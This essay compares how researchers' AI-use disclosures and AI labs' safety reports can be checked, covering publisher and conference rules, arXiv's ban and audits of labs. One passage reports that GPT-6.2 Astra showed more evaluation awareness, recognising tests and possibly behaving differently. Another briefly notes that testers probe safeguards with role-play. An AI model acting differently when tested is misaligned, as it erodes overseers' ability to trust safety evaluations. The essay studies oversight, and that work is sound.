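# Checking what researchers say about their use of AI, and what AI labs say about their own safety tests

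## What is self-reported, and what it would mean to check it

Many journals and conferences ask researchers for an AI-use disclosure, a statement of whether and how they used AI tools in making a paper. AI labs, the companies that build AI models, publish the results of safety tests that they ran on their own models. Readers mostly have to take the word of the researchers and labs, who have a stake in what they report.

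In an ordinary case, a doctor who has run a trial of a blood-pressure drug might send the write-up to a journal and tick a box on the submission form that reads "AI used for language editing only".

The other case is a real report, which the lab Anthropic published on 1 September 2026 about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model does not cross a danger threshold it calls CB-2. A model above that threshold could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

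Both statements may well be true. Each needs a different check, depending on which part of it is in doubt.

### How a paper reaches print

An author submits a manuscript to a journal or, in computer science, very often to a conference. Editors or conference chairs look at it first and may reject it without a full review (a desk rejection). Otherwise they send it to a few researchers in the same field for peer review. The reviewers can object that a sample is too small or that a conclusion goes beyond the data. But they work from the manuscript, seldom see the laboratory, and generally assume that the author did what the manuscript describes.

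Many authors also post the manuscript on a preprint server, a public archive such as arXiv or bioRxiv where anyone can read a paper before peer review or without it. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by *Nature*, gives an expected total of over 900,000 preprints for 2026, a quarter more than in 2025. It also describes a comparison of about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their reviewed versions, in which the main conclusions changed substantially in only 10% of cases. The comparison covered only abstracts, and only preprints that journals later accepted, so it can't show how much bad work reviewers rejected. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reports a rise in AI-assisted submissions to its two servers, though so far a smaller one than other archives face.

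The doctor's tick-box discloses very little, and many journals would not require even that. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) notes that grammar correction typically needs no formal declaration under their guidelines. The computer scientist Kretschmer (2026) gives more detail in *On AI Disclosures*. He lists the tasks he gave to the model GPT-5.6 Sol: finding examples of computer use in mathematics, searching for legal precedent, recalling words he knew only by their definitions, and helping with the bibliography. He adds that all of the writing is human. His disclosure is far more informative than a tick, but it is no easier for a reader to confirm.

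### How a lab tests a model and reports on it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves against its developer's intentions, or whether its safeguards work. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the simpler tests, in which testers send the model harmful requests and check whether it refuses. Other testers try to get past the safeguards with role-play or repeated questioning.

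Answering a question like CB-2 requires more elaborate tests. Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence work through weapons scenarios with the model and score how much it helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). It also had the model design RNA sequences, a task for which 57 people had already provided a human baseline.

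The lab reports all this in a system card, a document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that usually comes out with the model. The card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the models, the models' abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and safeguards. OpenAI also writes in the card that GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement, while its sibling GPT-6.2 Astra does, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

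Three things complicate any such verdict:

- A lab saves many versions of a model in the course of training. Each is a checkpoint, and a score belongs to the checkpoint that produced it.
- The score also depends on elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, further training) that testers put into bringing out what the model can do. A model that lacks a skill and a model whose testers never coaxed the skill out of it get the same low mark.
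- The model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises the test as a test and perhaps behaves differently because of it. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the same passages in thezvi.

### Three kinds of claim

The doctor's paper and Anthropic's card each contain claims about who or what did the work, how it was done, and what the results were. Checking each kind of claim requires different evidence.

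| Claim about | The drug paper | The Mythos 5.1 card | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | AI edited the language and did nothing else | Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house | Drafts, chat logs, staff and contract records |
| Procedure | Patients got the drug or a dummy pill at random | Testers used a certain checkpoint, with certain tools and time | Trial plan, raw data, test logs, settings |
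| Findings | The drug lowers blood pressure | The model falls short of CB-2 | A fresh trial; fresh tests with strong elicitation |

The doctor's tick doesn't show whether the drug works. Even if the tick is honest and an AI tool only fixed her commas, the drug may do nothing, because she may have miscounted or had bad luck with her sample. If she lied and a model drafted the whole paper, that wouldn't change her patients' blood pressure. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) similarly argues that a disclosure can document where an author used a model, but cannot establish that the author understands the resulting claims and can defend them.

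*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) cites a count of 100 non-existent references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Anyone can detect a fake reference by looking it up, whether a chatbot or a careless human invented it.

The doctor's case is the one place where how a paper was made can affect its findings. A language tool can turn "was associated with lower pressure" into "lowered pressure", which is a stronger medical claim. Mirončuk says the typical risk of language editing is a shift in meaning, and recommends comparing the versions before and after. So a reviewer who sees the tick might know where to look, but would still have to compare the versions.

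Disclosure of AI use is a weak guide to whether a paper's findings are correct, but it is still worth asking for, partly because a record of how the work was done matters in its own right. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) relays the argument of the ethicists Resnik and Hosseini that a paper without disclosure can mask who actually performed parts of the work.

Anthropic's card contains a claim about procedure that outside readers can check only in part. In its summary of findings on catastrophic risk, the company writes that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final checkpoint. A few pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier checkpoint without the usual safeguards against harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. The specialists who rated the weapons scenarios also generally used the earlier checkpoint, and the CB-2 judgment relies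 heavily on their ratings, though the automated tests for CB-2 used the final version. The longer account is presumably accurate, and its reason for using the earlier checkpoint is sensible. Careful readers can notice the mismatch, but they can't use the published pages to test Anthropic's claim that the earlier checkpoint is "representative".

Even when the procedure is fully specified, someone has to judge whether the scores add up to "below CB-2". The biology specialists gave a median score of 2, and no specialist has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic also relied on weaknesses that are harder to count, such as poor strategic judgment and a shortage of new ideas. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the company's conclusion on the public evidence but doubts some of the elicitation. In the RNA task, the human participants had two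 to three hours each. The reviewers estimate that the model had about $50 of computing and that the humans had two to ten times the resources. If they're right, the card could describe that test accurately and the model could still be better at the task than its score indicates.

### Why readers rely on the reporter's word

Only the doctor was at her desk when she wrote, and only Anthropic's staff and its invited testers were there for the tests, which mostly explains why we rely on their accounts. Journals use an honour system, trusting people to report truthfully without routine checks, largely because they have few alternatives. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* bans its peer reviewers from using AI tools. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss whether private AI systems might be an acceptable exception, and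 concede that the journal has "no way of verifying" what type of model a reviewer uses.

Even honest people can't easily prove what they say, because both of the opening statements partly claim an absence, one of further AI use and the other of a dangerous skill. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes this point about reviewers, who, if they used no AI, "cannot demonstrate the absence". The doctor could hand over every draft she has, and a suspicious editor could still wonder whether she left out an AI chat.

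Labs' claims are also hard to check because labs withhold some details deliberately and with good reason. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help someone do so. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own tests, but outsiders, who may not have one, usually lack the access to check them. They add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a test was run or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

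### Four kinds of check

People who call for "checking" can mean any of four activities, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

An editor or a script can check whether a paper includes a disclosure of AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) did this for two computer-science conferences and found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. The check takes little effort and finds missing disclosures, but it can't detect false ones. A missing disclosure also doesn't show that anyone hid anything, because researchers may not know when to disclose. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026), written for Oxford University Press, reports a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear on this.

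**Verification** means confirming a specific claim with evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter's word. For the lab, it might mean reading the computer logs to see which checkpoint produced which score. For the doctor, a quick check could be an AI-text detector, software that estimates from wording alone how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Any such check has a false-positive rate, the share of cases without AI use that it wrongly flags. If it flags 20 out of 1,000 papers whose authors used no AI, the rate is 2%. The word "only" in the doctor's box makes her statement even harder to check. She has already admitted that a tool went over her prose, so a high score would fit her account about as well as it would fit a lie.

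**Repeating the work** means that another team runs the trial on new patients, or the test on the same model, to see whether they get the same result. This checks the findings directly but shows hardly anything about how the original work was produced. For example, a second trial could confirm a drug's effect without revealing anything about who wrote the first paper.

Repeating a lab's test is hard, partly because small choices can affect the results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises a research post in which Anthropic warned that it matters, for example, whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. The version on general sale, Claude Fable 5.1, also has extra safeguards that block some biology tasks, so an outsider who tried the CB-2 tests on it might measure little more than the safeguards. Outside bodies also run their own tests. For instance,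 the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is useful new evidence, but it measures something different from Anthropic's tests.

An audit checks the process behind a piece of work. The auditor examines records, systems and claims to establish whether they are accurate and whether the organisation met the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI labs to see internal documents and interview staff, with higher levels of assurance when the auditor relies less on the company's word. *Inspectable AI for Science* proposes a more modest approach for papers, in which authors would document the AI system and its settings as part of the research record so that others could inspect them alongside the data.

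An audit gets closer to the work than any reading of the finished document, but good records don't guarantee a correct finding. When three chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1, two thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it a 0. An auditor could confirm that all three scores are genuine and that Anthropic copied them correctly, but that wouldn't resolve the specialists' disagreement.

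One way to get an auditor close enough is to have an outside assessor, called an embedded evaluator, work inside a lab with access to its internal models, records or staff. A lighter version would give an outside assessor all the non-public data behind a risk judgment and answers to follow-up questions. The outside reviewers who critiqued the CB-2 judgment ask for at least that much. They note that Anthropic gave third parties a checkpoint close to the final model for some other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

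## The rules that publishers, conferences and preprint servers have set

Most publishers now let authors use AI as long as they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. The *Science* journals at first banned AI-generated text completely, starting in January 2023 according to Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship* (2026), an unsigned compilation of publishers' policies. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reports that the journals reversed the ban that November, allowing authors to use AI in their research or writing if they noted it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements and disclosed the full prompt.

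Other publishers have also become more permissive about using AI and stricter about when and how authors disclose it, according to *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure* from SARUA, an association of southern African universities. It finds that the five largest publishers, which produce more than half of high-quality scholarly journals, agree on much. The main disagreement among them and other journals is over how much a chatbot can change an author's wording before she has to disclose it.

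### Humans answer for everything

Publishers agree that an AI tool cannot be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors and publishers, explains in *Authorship and AI tools* that a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. It also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement, because it isn't a legal entity. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) adds that an author has to approve the final version and make sure someone investigates any question about the paper's integrity.

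The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, updated its rules in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes its statement that authors are responsible for all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans". The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, states in *Use of AI by Authors* that authors should be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-generated text and images. They also may not cite AI output as a primary source.

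This kind of responsibility doesn't depend on disclosure. If the doctor's paper cites a trial that never took place, her editor can hold her to account without working out whether she or a chatbot invented it. The disclosure rules are weaker in this respect because they only work if authors say they used AI.

### What authors have to disclose

ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Authors should describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the relevant part of the manuscript. The text is unclear about whether they should disclose language polishing. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* calls spell-checking and grammar correction "generally viewed as acceptable", but gives them as an example right after telling authors to disclose "if and how" they used AI.

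Elsevier's policy, revised in June 2026, is much clearer. Authors put a separate declaration just before the reference list, where readers of the published article will see it. They name the tool, give the purpose, and confirm that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. They don't need to declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, or assistive technology they use solely because of a disability. But they do have to declare a tool that makes "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". They also have to declare a machine translation of their own text, and someone who knows both languages and the science should check it.

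Elsevier also distinguishes between using AI to prepare a manuscript and using it to do the research. If AI helped with the study, for example by writing code or analysing data, the Methods section should describe how it was used, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the work.

The *Science* journals now go use by use. Manusights' *Science Advances AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript reviews, sets out the categories:

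- Authors declare drafting, translation and the editing of data visualisations in the acknowledgements, with the model's name and version.
- They describe data analysis, and any code that AI wrote or functionally changed, in the methods section, again with the name and version.
- They need no declaration for language refinement, literature searches, help with gathering references, or tidying code without changing what it does.

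Manusights' *Science AI Policy* notes that the journals' editorial policies also tell authors to mention in the cover letter any AI they used as a writing aid. Language refinement sounds like a writing aid, so a cautious author might mention it to the editor even though she needn't declare it to readers.

RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), whose author discloses that he used AI to research and organise it, summarises the JAMA Network's rules in detail. Authors don't have to report grammar and spelling checks, but they must report using AI for manuscript preparation, literature searches or translation in the Acknowledgment section. The report must include the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it. No other journal policy described here asks for dates, which an editor could check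 against a chat log if she requested one.

Springer Nature is fairly lenient about using AI to edit text. According to Balospe, authors in its Nature Portfolio journals report AI use in the Methods or Acknowledgements, but do not have to declare AI copy-editing. Wiley's 2023 guidelines similarly did not cover spelling, grammar or general editing.

Computer-science conferences disagree on whether authors must disclose using AI to edit their language. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many of these conferences, adopted a policy in 2023 that asks authors to disclose AI-generated content in a paper but exempts basic spelling and grammar checks. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) exempted help with a paper's language from disclosure at its 2023 conference. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set a stricter rule for 2026, requiring authors to disclose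 any use of a language model and threatening desk rejection for those who didn't.

There are good practical reasons to exempt polishing. Many researchers write in a second language, and readers would soon learn very little from a declaration that nearly everyone has to make. But the exemption depends on the purpose of an edit, so even the change from "was associated with" to "lowered" in the doctor's paper might well count as language refinement under the *Science* rules, and readers would then not be told about the one edit that mattered.

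### One paper under three policies

Suppose the doctor writes her own draft and pastes it into a chatbot, which rewrites many sentences for clarity and moves a few. She also has the chatbot write the script that compares blood pressure in the two groups of patients, and she asks it to put together her reference list.

| What the chatbot did | Elsevier | *Science* journals | JAMA Network |
|---|---|---|---|
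| Rewrote and rearranged her sentences | Declare it before the reference list | No declaration, though perhaps a note in the cover letter | Probably disclose it in the Acknowledgment, since this is more than a grammar check |
| Wrote the analysis script | Describe it in detail in the Methods | Describe it in the methods, with model name and version | Describe it in the Methods, with software name and version |
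| Put together the reference list | Declare it | No declaration for help with gathering references | Forbidden |

The doctor could be honest at all three and still publish three different accounts of the same work. Readers would learn only about the script at *Science*, but about everything she used AI for at Elsevier. At the JAMA Network, she would have to redo the references without AI before submitting. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a missing AI statement unless they know which journal published the paper, and a count of disclosures across journals partly reflects the journals' rules.

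The three policies do agree about the script, which is the part most likely to affect the result. A mistake in the doctor's prose might mislead a reader, but a script that mixed up the two groups would reverse her finding. Elsevier applies the same standards of validity and reproducibility to code whether or not AI wrote it. That seems right, because if the doctor shares her script and data, another researcher can rerun the analysis, which would be a better check than any statement about which model she used.

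If the chatbot only reformats a script that the doctor wrote herself, she reports it in Elsevier's AI declaration instead of the Methods, and at *Science* she doesn't report it at all. To use the *Science* exemption properly, she has to know that the script still does what it did before, so she would need to test it.

### Uses that journals forbid

Some journals ban certain uses of AI instead of asking authors to disclose them. The JAMA Network doesn't let authors use AI to generate or format references, and tells them to use an ordinary reference manager. It also no longer accepts opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments that an author drafted with AI. RheumNow links the first ban to the plausible citations of nonexistent papers that editors have been receiving, sometimes under the names of real researchers. It links the second to a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often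 from people with no expertise in the topic. The JAMA Network also bars authors from using AI to write their replies to reviewers.

Publishers restrict AI use more strictly for images than for text. Elsevier bases its rules on the difference between conceptual diagrams and images that represent research evidence, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. Authors may use AI to draw a flow chart if they say so in the caption, and to plot their results if the plot comes directly from their data by a method that others can reproduce. They may not use it to create or alter a microscope image or a patient's scan, unless AI imaging is part of the study's method. Even to adjust brightness and contrast, they must use established image-processing software. The JAMA Network has a similar ban for clinical images, and requires authors who make permitted adjustments to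 keep the unedited originals for review.

An editor who has the original image can compare it with the published one. Text has no such original unless authors save their drafts.

Journals also restrict how their reviewers use AI, mostly to protect confidentiality. The JAMA Network forbids them to enter a manuscript into an outside AI tool. Research funders have the same concern. The US National Institutes of Health bars its reviewers from uploading grant applications, according to Nair, writing for the editing company Enago. Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the language of a report if they disclose it and use a "private" tool that doesn't retain or learn from what they enter. They may not upload the manuscript even to a private tool, because it belongs to a third party.

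### What happens if the statement is missing

Many of the rules are much vaguer about consequences than about formatting. Elsevier supplies a template for the declaration and says where to put it, but names no penalty for leaving it out, though it warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection. ICMJE writes that nondisclosure "may require corrective action" and may sometimes count as misconduct. It also tells editors to be alert to the possibility that authors won't disclose AI use even when asked, which acknowledges how much the rules depend on authors' honesty.

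Elsevier says authors should keep a record of the AI tools they used, which may include logs, prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and be able to provide documentation if an editor asks. These records could support a claim such as "I rewrote the chatbot's second paragraph", but Elsevier doesn't say how often its editors will ask for them.

Journals can do more to check compliance when a rule requires something they can look for. Phelan (2026) reports in *First Editorial of 2026* that *Science* worked with the company DataSeer over the past year to evaluate whether authors had shared the data and code behind their papers, as its policy requires. A missing dataset is fairly easy to notice, but a paper may lack an AI statement simply because its author didn't use AI.

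The most serious penalty for a published paper is retraction, and the new version of COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), dated 4 September 2025, mentions AI. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE recommends retracting papers with "any form of misrepresentation". The examples it quotes are deception, fraud, identity theft, fictitious authorship and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". COPE (2025) pointed its members to that report in its October newsletter.

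This is hard to reconcile with COPE's own description of retraction as a way to correct the literature and warn readers about findings they can't rely on, "not to punish the authors". The doctor's trial could still be sound even if a chatbot wrote her discussion section and she hid it. An editor would need some further reason to retract the paper, perhaps that an author who concealed one thing may have concealed others.

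The quoted clause also doesn't define how much AI use counts as "involvement". Presumably an editor would apply the journal's own disclosure rule, so heavy language editing could be grounds for retraction at one journal and exempt at another.

When editors can't establish what happened, they can publish an expression of concern, which is milder than a retraction and warns readers about a possible problem. COPE issued separate guidance on these notices. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists the criteria, which include credible concerns with inconclusive evidence of misconduct, and cases where authors can't immediately supply information the editor has requested. Many suspicions about hidden AI use would probably fit these criteria better than those for retraction.

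COPE wants editors to act as soon as possible once they are convinced, without waiting for a university's investigation or an uncooperative author. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many faulty papers, told Retraction Watch that "as soon as possible" was too vague, and that a notice should follow the decision within a few weeks. It can now take many months.

### arXiv's one-year ban

The preprint server arXiv has a much more definite penalty, though for a different offence, failing to check what a language model produced. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its computer science section, announced that authors could lose the right to submit for a year. His posts, quoted in FlowingData (2026), cite arXiv's code of conduct, which makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced. He writes that "we can't trust anything in the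 paper" if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check the model's output.

The fullest account of how this works is an interview with arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, in CERN Courier (2026). Incontrovertible evidence includes references to papers that don't exist, and remarks that a chatbot left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv runs a detection algorithm to find suspect papers. When a quality-assurance tool or a moderator flags a submission, arXiv holds it for review and often rejects it. If a bad paper gets through, readers can file a complaint under the code of conduct.

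A suspended author can ask for reinstatement when the year is over. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote in an early summary of Dietterich's note that any later submission would first have to be accepted elsewhere. But Sigurðsson says that arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and that after three such submissions there are typically no further restrictions.

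The ban applies to unchecked errors, not to undisclosed use of AI. The Next Web points out that researchers can still use language models for drafting, editing or analysis. An author who had a chatbot write an entire paper, checked every line and disclosed nothing would not break this rule. She might break another, because arXiv has asked authors since 2023 to report significant use of text generators. An author who fully disclosed her use of a chatbot but left in one of its invented references could be banned for a year.

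The ban is far easier to apply fairly than a disclosure rule because it depends on defects in the paper itself, not on what the author says about it. A moderator has to establish that a cited paper doesn't exist, or find a sentence in which a chatbot addresses its user, and the author can check the same evidence. The moderator doesn't need to know how the author worked or what she intended.

Joint responsibility is harder to apply. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, so one person's carelessness can cost the others a year. CERN Courier describes two limits:

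- The principle covers only people who agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson calls adding an author without their knowledge "a major academic misconduct", which would generally lead arXiv to refer the case to the institutions concerned.
- arXiv wouldn't suspend a physics collaboration with thousands of members. It would leave the collaboration to find and sanction the person who posted without clearance, and might also suspend that person itself.

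Sigurðsson says that arXiv has had several cases of members bypassing their collaboration's internal process, and of outsiders adding a collaboration's name without telling it.

One objection is that arXiv can't enforce this at scale. Its rejection rate has risen, and the number of papers it holds for review has risen faster. Sigurðsson concedes that this puts "a major strain" on the staff and volunteer moderators. Detection tools also go out of date quickly, as models improve and authors adapt to arXiv's measures. He says there are enough possible tools, but testing them and putting them into production is difficult when they stay useful for such a short time.

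arXiv's rule will surely miss many papers, and those it catches will tend to come from the most careless authors. Someone could get past it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and looking up each reference, though looking up references is what arXiv wants authors to do. Errors that leave no obvious trace are a more serious gap. If a chatbot made up a plausible blood-pressure reading and the doctor didn't notice, a moderator would have no incontrovertible evidence of the error.

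arXiv has also tried to reduce the number of papers that its moderators have to judge at all. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. First-time contributors need an endorsement from an established author, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Both measures hand part of the checking to people outside arXiv, and both have a cost for honest newcomers, who may have sound work to post and nobody to vouch for them.

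## Three views: trust the reporter, check the report, or judge the work itself

Elsevier's declaration and arXiv's ban rest on different ideas about what makes a paper trustworthy. Elsevier asks an author what she did and mostly believes her, while arXiv's moderators look for fake references and don't need her account. People who argue about these rules, or about labs' safety reports, tend to hold one of three views. Some would trust the reporter and hold a named person responsible if the work proves wrong. Others want independent evidence for what the reporter says. A third group would ignore how the work was done and judge only whether it is sound. The views overlap, and some people defend more than one.

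### Trust the reporter, and hold someone responsible

In 2023, the ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and Gregory Kaebnick argued that journals should make authors disclose AI help with writing. Two years later they had changed their minds. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, go through three reasons for a mandate and reject each of them for "writing assistance", by which they mean revising existing text for grammar, style and readability:

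- Authors shouldn't take credit for a machine's work. But nobody credits a word processor or a thesaurus, and AI tools are becoming just as ordinary a part of writing.
- Readers could be more careful with passages that a chatbot had touched. But a disclosure would have to identify those passages, and most authors will write one blanket sentence that doesn't.
- Editors need to know whether a paper broke the journal's rules. But no journal banned writing assistance, they write, so disclosing it couldn't reveal a breach.

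Hosseini and colleagues' main practical argument against mandatory disclosure is that a mandate only increases transparency if journals can enforce it, and journals can't, because nobody can reliably detect AI-generated text. This seems to overlook researchers who would follow the rule even if it weren't enforced. But then only honest researchers would face the harms of disclosing, which Hosseini and colleagues think could be serious. A disclosure might suggest to a reviewer that English is the author's second language, and earlier studies report bias against such authors.

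There is some indirect evidence for a penalty. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated part of a project to either a PhD student or a language model. Participants considered delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects, and expected less accurate work. But the participants were laypeople, and reviewers may react differently.

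Hosseini and colleagues propose an optional checkbox for disclosing AI use, hidden until the paper is published. Hiding it would protect authors from bias just as well if disclosure were compulsory, so the worry about bias is a reason to hide disclosures but not to make them optional. The case for optional disclosure depends on the other arguments, especially the one about enforcement.

If authors don't have to say how they wrote a paper, someone still has to answer for it. The philosopher Udo Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, and some authors now send him two or three article-length manuscripts a week. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) says each paper should have a guarantor, "an identifiable, sanctionable human" who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if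 they aren't. He notes that the idea predates AI. Drummond Rennie of *JAMA* and his colleagues argued for guarantors long ago.

Avi Staiman, who owns a company that sells services to authors, has turned this into a form. His *Back to Basics* (2026), published on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, proposes that authors affirm three things: that they take full responsibility for the data and analysis, that AI tools did not replace their judgment in analytical decisions, and that the work meets the journal's standards for reproducibility. Journals would penalise bad results instead of AI use. They would retract a paper with fabricated data, correct minor errors, and do nothing about undisclosed help with the prose without signs of misconduct or deception. Staiman would still require disclosure where AI was used on the data, the statistics or the code. The second affirmation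 is a problem for his case, because an editor can't verify it any more easily than the disclosures he wants to drop.

Staiman's essay became a test of his argument when a reader ran it through the AI-text detector Pangram, which scored it as 100% AI-generated. Staiman answered that he had written a rough draft, had GPT turn it into an essay, and then revised the result substantially. He wrote that he signs off on every word, so he didn't think using GPT made much difference. The essay now carries a note explaining this. Someone from a social-science journal replied that the journal would reject such a piece because it allows AI only for checking grammar. So at least one journal now bans much of what Hosseini and colleagues call writing assistance. Readers could assess Staiman's reasoning without the note, which exists only because someone checked the essay.

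Brundage and colleagues want to end the practice of relying on labs' word, but they grant much of the case for it. They acknowledge that many AI companies invest substantially in safety, that company staff know things outsiders don't, and that some details should stay secret. They also accept that audits will always be some burden, and that if only some companies submit to them, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage. One could add that Anthropic disclosed that several of its Mythos 5.1 scores came from an earlier checkpoint, which a company trying to mislead its readers would probably have left out.

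### Check the report

Staiman also gives some of the best evidence against relying on authors' honesty. In an earlier essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, he writes that he has trained over 30,000 researchers in using AI, and that they often confess to using it more than they like to admit. They mostly keep quiet because a single hostile editor or reviewer could get the paper rejected. Some also know that publishers don't look very hard. His company is getting many more requests to "de-AI" texts by removing the signs that a chatbot wrote or translated them.

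Staiman concludes that journals should make disclosure less frightening. But if authors take a risk by disclosing AI use and almost none by staying silent, an editor also learns very little from a missing disclosure. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 authors had a chatbot draft part of their paper, and that 50 of them admit it. If the editor picks one of the 950 papers without a disclosure, there is a 47% chance that a chatbot drafted part of it, barely less than the 50% chance for all 1,000 papers. If 450 had admitted it, the chance would be 9%. How much a missing disclosure means therefore depends on what share of chatbot users disclose, and the editor can't learn that from the disclosures.

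Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks authors who hide AI use are being dishonest, and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. "I would describe it as a lie," he says in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* (Bradford). But he doesn't think this justifies detection software. He wants journals to drop vague exemptions such as "light editing" and retract clearly improper papers faster.

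The chairs of some large conferences have gone much further. NeurIPS (2026) required submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view, to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing or similar changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs then ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They decided to reject 178 and asked for proof of the authors' own work on another 123. In 22 of the rejections, the authors' statements counted against them because they had denied or not mentioned using AI, while Pangram had flagged at least half of the text.

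The chairs accept that an author can use AI responsibly, by checking every line and using it only to rephrase her own ideas. But they object that readers can't tell her apart from an author who did neither, so she has to show the difference herself. To appeal, an author supplies a version history showing the paper before the AI edits, just after them, and at submission. She then shows that the AI added no new substance and that a human checked the result. The chairs expect this kind of audit trail to become standard.

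This is much better evidence than a signed statement, though authors could presumably fake a history. Asking for it is hardest on honest people who didn't know they would need records. The chairs say the research community shouldn't have to do the extra work of drawing finer distinctions among borderline cases. That is reasonable given the work involved, but it won't comfort an author who lost her paper because nobody drew those distinctions.

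ICML, another machine-learning conference, checked its reviewers, some of whom had agreed to use no AI at all. The organisers had not assigned that rule to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers used AI anyway, and that the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. The chairs punished the broken promise and make no judgment about the quality of the reviews. They defend the penalty as a way to protect "our trust in each other", and see enforcement as part of what keeps an honour system working. They think they caught only some of the most careless cases, so the episode shows that people break such promises but not how many do.

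Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about labs, where the problem of the silent author recurs with much more money involved. A company that competes on speed and market position also has to decide when its own product is too risky to release, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow its tests or approve a model early. A careful company spends more on safety, but a careless one can publish much the same claims for less. Customers who can't tell them apart will reward the careless one. An audit would let the careful company prove it deserves their business.

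Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that the developers then fixed. That is good evidence that outsiders can be useful, though the companies might have found some of the problems themselves. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a stake in the answer, much as Staiman does.

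### Judge the work

Schuklenk wants a guarantor because he thinks editors should stop asking who wrote a paper. He argues that a journal exists to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution, and that reviewers assess whether the argument and evidence support the conclusions. In double-anonymised review, editors remove the authors' names because they are irrelevant to the paper's merits. He would let hiring committees and funders investigate who deserves the credit if they want to know.

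Mirończuk, in his October 2026 paper, gives a more careful argument for why disclosure can't settle whether an author used AI responsibly. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. An author takes real responsibility for a claim only if she has access to the reasons it depends on. Otherwise her responsibility is nominal.
2. She has that access if she can understand, justify and defend the claim. Mirończuk calls this capacity authorial warrant. She needs it for the claims in her own contribution, not for the whole paper.
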